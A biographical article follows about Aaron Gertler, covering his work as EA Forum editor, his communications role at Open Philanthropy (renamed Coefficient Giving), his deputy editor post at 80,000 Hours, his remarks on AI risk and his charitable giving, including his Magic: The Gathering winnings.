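Two of them drew useful replies. In July 2020 he reposted *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, by the machine learning researcher David Krueger. It collected quick reasons for dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction, such as that the idea comes from science fiction, that nobody can test it, or that today's systems are too stupid. Krueger thought many of these reactions rested on misunderstandings. A commenter who claimed to be one of the more senior researchers in AI safety said that the list mocked sceptics by giving them weak arguments, and that posts like it put him off the discussion. Gertler partly agreed. He would not have called the heuristics "good", and he thought Krueger could have kept them simple with less caricature, but he thought many people really believed the crude versions.

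The other, *What is an example of recent, tangible progress in AI safety research?* (Gertler, 2021), was a newcomer's question he copied from Reddit to the Forum, where there were people who could answer it. The thread was small, with 35 points, but the answers ranged from abstract mathematics to working systems. Two people picked the same paper, on training a language model to write summaries using human feedback. One of them liked it because making the model safer had also made it work better.

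### Growth

Someone replying to Gertler's farewell post wrote that the Forum was more than four times as big as when he joined, but didn't say whether they meant readers, posts, comments or something else.

It is also hard to say how much of the growth was due to him. The Forum got new software just as he arrived, and the movement was growing. In 2021, CEA doubled the planned size of its London conference about a month beforehand. The replies to his farewell post are better evidence of what he added. One person said they would not have felt nearly as comfortable posting without his encouragement and offers to edit. Another called him the best forum moderator they had ever seen. People are generous in farewell threads, but many thanked him for the same specific things, reading drafts and making newcomers feel welcome. His farewell post has 379 points, more than any other on his profile.

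One respondent to the leaders' survey said that what bothered them most about the movement was time-consuming and off-putting online interaction, and gave the Forum as the example.

### The successors

Gertler helped find his own replacement. He asked Lizka Vaintrob, who was working on CEA's events, if she would like to hear about the opening, because he liked her writing and thought she would be good at juggling the job's many parts. He told her that CEA would not expect anyone to take on everything he did, but she took on a lot of it. Her post *Hello from the new Content Specialist at CEA* lists both newsletters, feedback on drafts, workshops, contests, question-and-answer sessions and some moderation.

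In *About my job* (2023), she quotes Gertler's description of the constant stream of requests and says it rings very true. She found moderation stressful and hired new moderators partly so she could do less of it. She and a colleague also tried to think of a clearer job title, but gave up after coming up with "Forum Gardener".

Toby Tremlett joined in November 2023 and worked alongside Vaintrob until about March 2024. He had applied for the job years earlier and been turned down at the first stage. Gertler advised him then to save his good emails and use them as writing samples. Tremlett thought this was mad until he had received more emails from other people. He started as Content Manager, a title Gertler never held, and is now Content Strategist.

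*Writing about my job* (Tremlett, 2025) describes a job more focused on targets than the one Gertler described. One target was for 8,587 different people to log in to the Forum in 2025. The newsletter, the digest and choosing posts to feature take up to a quarter of Tremlett's time. He spends much of the rest finding authors, running themed events and trying to reach a bigger audience. In 2026 the Forum had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. A colleague warned Tremlett that progress would be hard without more people, and the team hoped to hire another content manager.

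## Communications at Open Philanthropy and writing for 80,000 Hours, 2022 to 2026

When he left the Centre for Effective Altruism, Gertler said he would help Open Philanthropy's researchers publish more of their work. He joined Open Philanthropy as a communications officer in January 2022, about four years after it had turned him down for a research job. One reader of his farewell post was sorry to lose him from the Forum but thought that making more of Open Philanthropy's work public would be worth it.

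It is hard to tell how much of that he did, because communications staff mostly work on text published under other people's names. In a note left with a donation to Our World in Data, a website of statistics on global problems, Gertler wrote that his work required him to gather data on many global phenomena and that he used the site more than any other source. He may have meant this job or his next one, because the note is dated January, without a year.

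Gertler also posted on the EA Forum. His own list has 17 posts from January 2022 to November 2025, compared with roughly 200 from his last three years at CEA. Nine link to other people's work, such as a reporter's investigation of turmeric tainted with lead. Three share his employer's news or research. The other five are two personal essays, a question, a page of links for newcomers and a notice about a $5,000 fellowship.

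### Publishing for a grantmaker

The first of the three, *Announcing the launch of Open Phil's new website*, came in June 2022. It described easier navigation, filters for sorting the organisation's publications, and a shorter mission statement, "to help others as much as we can with the resources available to us". This replaced a statement from Open Philanthropy's early days as a project of GiveWell. Gertler's name is on the Forum version, but Open Philanthropy used the same words on its own site, so he may not have written them.

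Readers were not impressed by Open Philanthropy's new website. One commenter compared the text-heavy "About" page unfavourably with the roomier one on the Gates Foundation's site, but was only 20% to 50% sure of these criticisms. Someone also suggested that Open Philanthropy consider starting the design again. In the replies to *Announcing the launch of Open Phil's new website*, Gertler agreed with most of one long critique. He called the site "a weird project" that had passed between owners and developers for about two years, and he wasn't sure how much anyone had tested the final design as a whole. This was unusually frank for someone announcing a launch, but he had joined only five months earlier and was mostly criticising other people's decisions.

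That summer Open Philanthropy also ran the Cause Exploration Prizes, which offered $120,000 for written work on global health and wellbeing. Chris Smith posted the announcement in May and the results in September. Gertler's profile lists both posts under Smith's name, which probably means that Gertler was a co-author. Smith seems to have led the project, and how much Gertler contributed is unclear. Gertler was apparently still learning the basics of the subject, as two weeks after the prizes opened he asked Forum users where he could learn how researchers calculate disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and funders use the measure to compare health problems.

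In February 2024, Gertler posted a list of social science questions about global health and wellbeing that Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to study, sharing credit with the organization's account. Of his posts from this period, it is the closest match to the job he had described and the longest, at 17 minutes' reading. It showed outsiders directly what a large funder wanted to know. It has 167 points and eight comments, but it is unclear from these whether any social scientist took up a question.

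His post on mirror bacteria drew more attention, though it only shared a link. Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Scientists would have to build them entirely from mirror images of the molecules that natural bacteria use. In notes to its podcast, 80,000 Hours (2026) explains that immune systems recognise threats by molecular shape, so many of their defences would probably fail against mirror bacteria. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't infect them either. They might therefore spread through soil and dust and infect people, livestock and plants. Scientists who follow the field think mirror bacteria could be feasible in 10 to 30 years, possibly sooner.

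In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror organisms in the journal *Science*. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had once hoped to make such organisms. A longer technical report explained that they had gone public because others would almost certainly have noticed the problem later, when there would have been less time to stop the research. Gertler's post linking to the technical report on Stanford's website has 249 points, more than any of his posts about his employer. His highest-scoring post of these years, at about 350 points, is also a link, to a newsletter piece called "No Silver Bullet Solutions for the Werewolf Crisis".

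Much of a communications officer's work is dealing with trouble, which leaves less of a record. In a later comment, Gertler wrote that the collapse of FTX had cost him thousands of dollars, destroyed one of his favourite video games and made his job much harder for the next year, though he didn't say how.

### The new name

On 18 November 2025 Gertler announced that Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. The most practical reason was that people kept confusing it with other organisations. Staff had met journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI and grant applicants who thought it belonged to the Open Society Foundations. The organisation still valued openness and sharing its reasoning, but no longer wanted them to be central to its identity.

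It was also changing how it worked with donors. Good Ventures, its main funder, planned to keep increasing its giving, but other donors could now support particular funds instead of the organisation as a whole. The organisation acknowledged in its announcement that this might move its overall spending somewhat away from what staff thought ideal. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Vox that a coefficient is a multiplier, and that in the new name "co" stood for collaboration with other givers and "efficient" was a reminder of effectiveness.

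The replies to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) were polite about the reasoning behind the new name but unenthusiastic about the name itself. One user, MaxRa, found it a bit complicated and less memorable than the old one. Another thought it was clever but nerdy and clunky. The best objection was that most people will never hear the explanation, so their first reaction matters more. The commenter who raised it asked whether anyone had tested the name on its intended audience.

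That was a fair question, but Forum readers are a poor test too, because they already knew what Open Philanthropy was, presumably unlike the people who confused it with OpenAI. A clumsy name may still be an improvement if nobody mistakes it for an AI company.

### 80,000 Hours

The renaming is Gertler's last known work for the grantmaker. His profile dates that job from 2022 to 2025, which suggests he left in the last six weeks of 2025. By April 2026 he was listing himself under 80,000 Hours, so he probably started there around the turn of the year. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that its web team hired three writer-researchers and a content associate in the second half of 2025. It doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether Gertler was one.

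80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* now lists him as Deputy Editor on the web team. The entries for the chief executive, the podcast host Rob Wiblin and the co-founder Benjamin Todd link to archives of their articles, but Gertler's doesn't, and he has no known byline on the site. A deputy editor can shape a lot of text without being credited, so outsiders can't judge the quality of his work there.

The web team's work is much clearer. In early 2025, some months before Gertler arrived, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled.

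The organisation kept its old articles on other subjects online but warned that it might promote them less. It would do little or no research into careers unconnected with AI. Topics such as biosecurity remained in scope where they overlapped with AI, because the organisation judged work by how much it would help AI go better rather than by how much it was about AI.

A commenter, Rocky, replied that 80,000 Hours should have launched the AI project under a separate name. Rocky argued that the old site had built up trust and search rankings over 13 years, and that newer groups could not quickly replace it. Rocky added that if AGI was five years away, the world also needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Someone replying for 80,000 Hours left open the possibility of a second site, but said the immediate decision was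 how to use the staff and website it already had. The website, they said, didn't reflect how urgent the team thought AI was.

Rocky's worry applies most to the web team. The job board can go on listing jobs outside AI with little extra effort, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its announcement that every article on another subject takes time from one on AI. By September, according to 80,000 Hours (2025), the web team had added a section on AI and was writing about dangers other than power-seeking AI systems. The team later helped Todd with a new edition of the organisation's career guide, which has two new chapters on AI. Penguin Random House scheduled it for May 2026. Gertler doesn't discuss the change of strategy in any of his Forum posts, and his taking a job at 80,000 Hours doesn't show that he agrees with all its forecasts.

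### What he has said about AI

Gertler has said little about AI under his own name, and almost nothing about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or how governments should regulate AI. Most of the AI material he shared as Forum editor was by other people.

Gertler made his broadest statement about AI when he donated to Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports journalism on the subject. He called AI "the world's most important story right now, for good or ill" and said more journalists should cover it, which someone could believe without thinking AI is likely to kill anyone.

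He was more personal in April 2026, when he listed what draws him to effective altruism. Under "Fear", Gertler wrote that he never wants to die, and that if he must, the cause should not be an autonomous drone or "some posthuman force I understand as well as chimps understand drones". He says the chance to fight a future without him or anyone else is a small part of what makes him work each day. This is the clearest sign that he takes the risk of extinction seriously, but it is one of seventeen motives on the list, and he doesn't estimate how likely the danger is or when it might come.

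In 2026, after the grantmaker Manifund hired a former FTX executive, Gertler commented that effective altruism's reputation now seemed to depend more on AI safety, and on its older association with GiveWell and earning to give, than on FTX. He based this on recent experience and gave no data. Elsewhere he said that AI-written text tends to be worse to read, and that his attempts to have AI explain a book's connection to the movement had been "mixed at best".

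### The case for giving

In 2016, Gertler wrote that he donated money because he was lucky to have a good life he hadn't earned, and he wanted to share it. In December 2025, Giving What We Can asked him to write about giving. He thought his earlier explanation was still true but had more to add, so he wrote "I donate because I love humanity".

Gertler's main example is a video of people rapping about Pokémon. It needed computers, video games, rap, YouTube and a contestant from Australia, so it depended on people from all over the world. He wants to help the people who live in those places now because they are part of the same story. He also argues that distance shouldn't matter. If he saw someone in San Diego have a cardiac arrest, he would call an ambulance, and if he saw a child in the Democratic Republic of the Congo sleeping without a mosquito net, he would buy one. He already knows such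 children exist, so he can buy nets for them without travelling there first.

Gertler also writes in the essay that he had met about five people in effective altruism when he pledged to give 10% of his income, and has since met several hundred. He trusts the charities he supports because of their published calculations and his conversations with people in the movement, but he acknowledges that he has never watched the charities' work in the field.

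*You should write about your giving*, from April 2026, applies his earlier advice about jobs to donations. Gertler complains that of the more than 10,000 Giving What We Can members who say they give 10%, about 95% never say anything more about it in public. Most of his friends are doctors, lawyers and insurance agents who won't change careers whatever he tells them, but many have asked him about charity because he talks about his own giving. He keeps a public spreadsheet, which takes him about 20 minutes a year. One person has tried to shame him for his choices in twelve years.

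Gertler wrote in passing that the average person can do much more good through work than through giving. A commenter named Vasco doubted this, arguing that the best charities may be 10 to 100 times as effective as average ones, while most people are only slightly better at their jobs than whoever would replace them.

Gertler replied that he meant people already interested in effective altruism, and offered a rough calculation. If an employee produces $2 million of value a year for an organisation and is 10% better than the next candidate, hiring that person is worth an extra $200,000. If the employee earns $100,000 and gives a tenth of it to a charity ten times as effective as the employer, the gift is worth $100,000 by the same measure, half the extra value from hiring the employee.

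The work comes out ahead only because Gertler chose the bottom of Vasco's range. At 20 times, the gift and the work are worth the same, and at 100 times the gift is worth five times as much. Vasco's deeper objection was to the $2 million. If a $100,000 job produced that much, funders should pay for more such jobs until the last one was worth about what it cost. Gertler had already pointed out that organisations say they are shorter of good people than of money, which would explain why such jobs remain worth more than they cost. Vasco answered that employers have a reason to say so when they are recruiting. But he also conceded that someone who knew of a charity so much better than an employer would probably apply only to places like that charity. Gertler admitted that his figures were old and might be flawed, and the exchange doesn't settle the question.

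*Seventeen reasons I'm here*, which he posted later that month, is less of an argument. His motives include guilt, which builds up each winter until he makes his yearly donations, and revenge for a man he met at a conference who died of malaria two months later. He admits to enjoying his Forum points, and says he now focuses on political donations, partly because he likes thinking about the people he is trying to defeat. When nothing else motivates him, he relies on expected utility, weighing how much good an action might do by how likely it is to work.

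His last post that month, "Starfish", links to a piece on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. It is unclear from his list of posts whether he wrote the piece. The post has 174 points, about twice as many as his direct appeal to write about giving.

Some of the money he gives away comes from playing Magic: The Gathering, a fantasy card game. High Impact Athletes, a group that encourages competitors to donate, says he won the DreamHack Arena Open as a tournament novice, beating the two top-ranked players in the world. He came second in the 2020 world championship. When he joined Open Philanthropy, he also became the first partnered streamer for Effective Giving Quest, which promotes donating among gamers. According to an older version of his profile, he gave half his winnings to charity. He now says he gives away most of them, about $60,000 so far.
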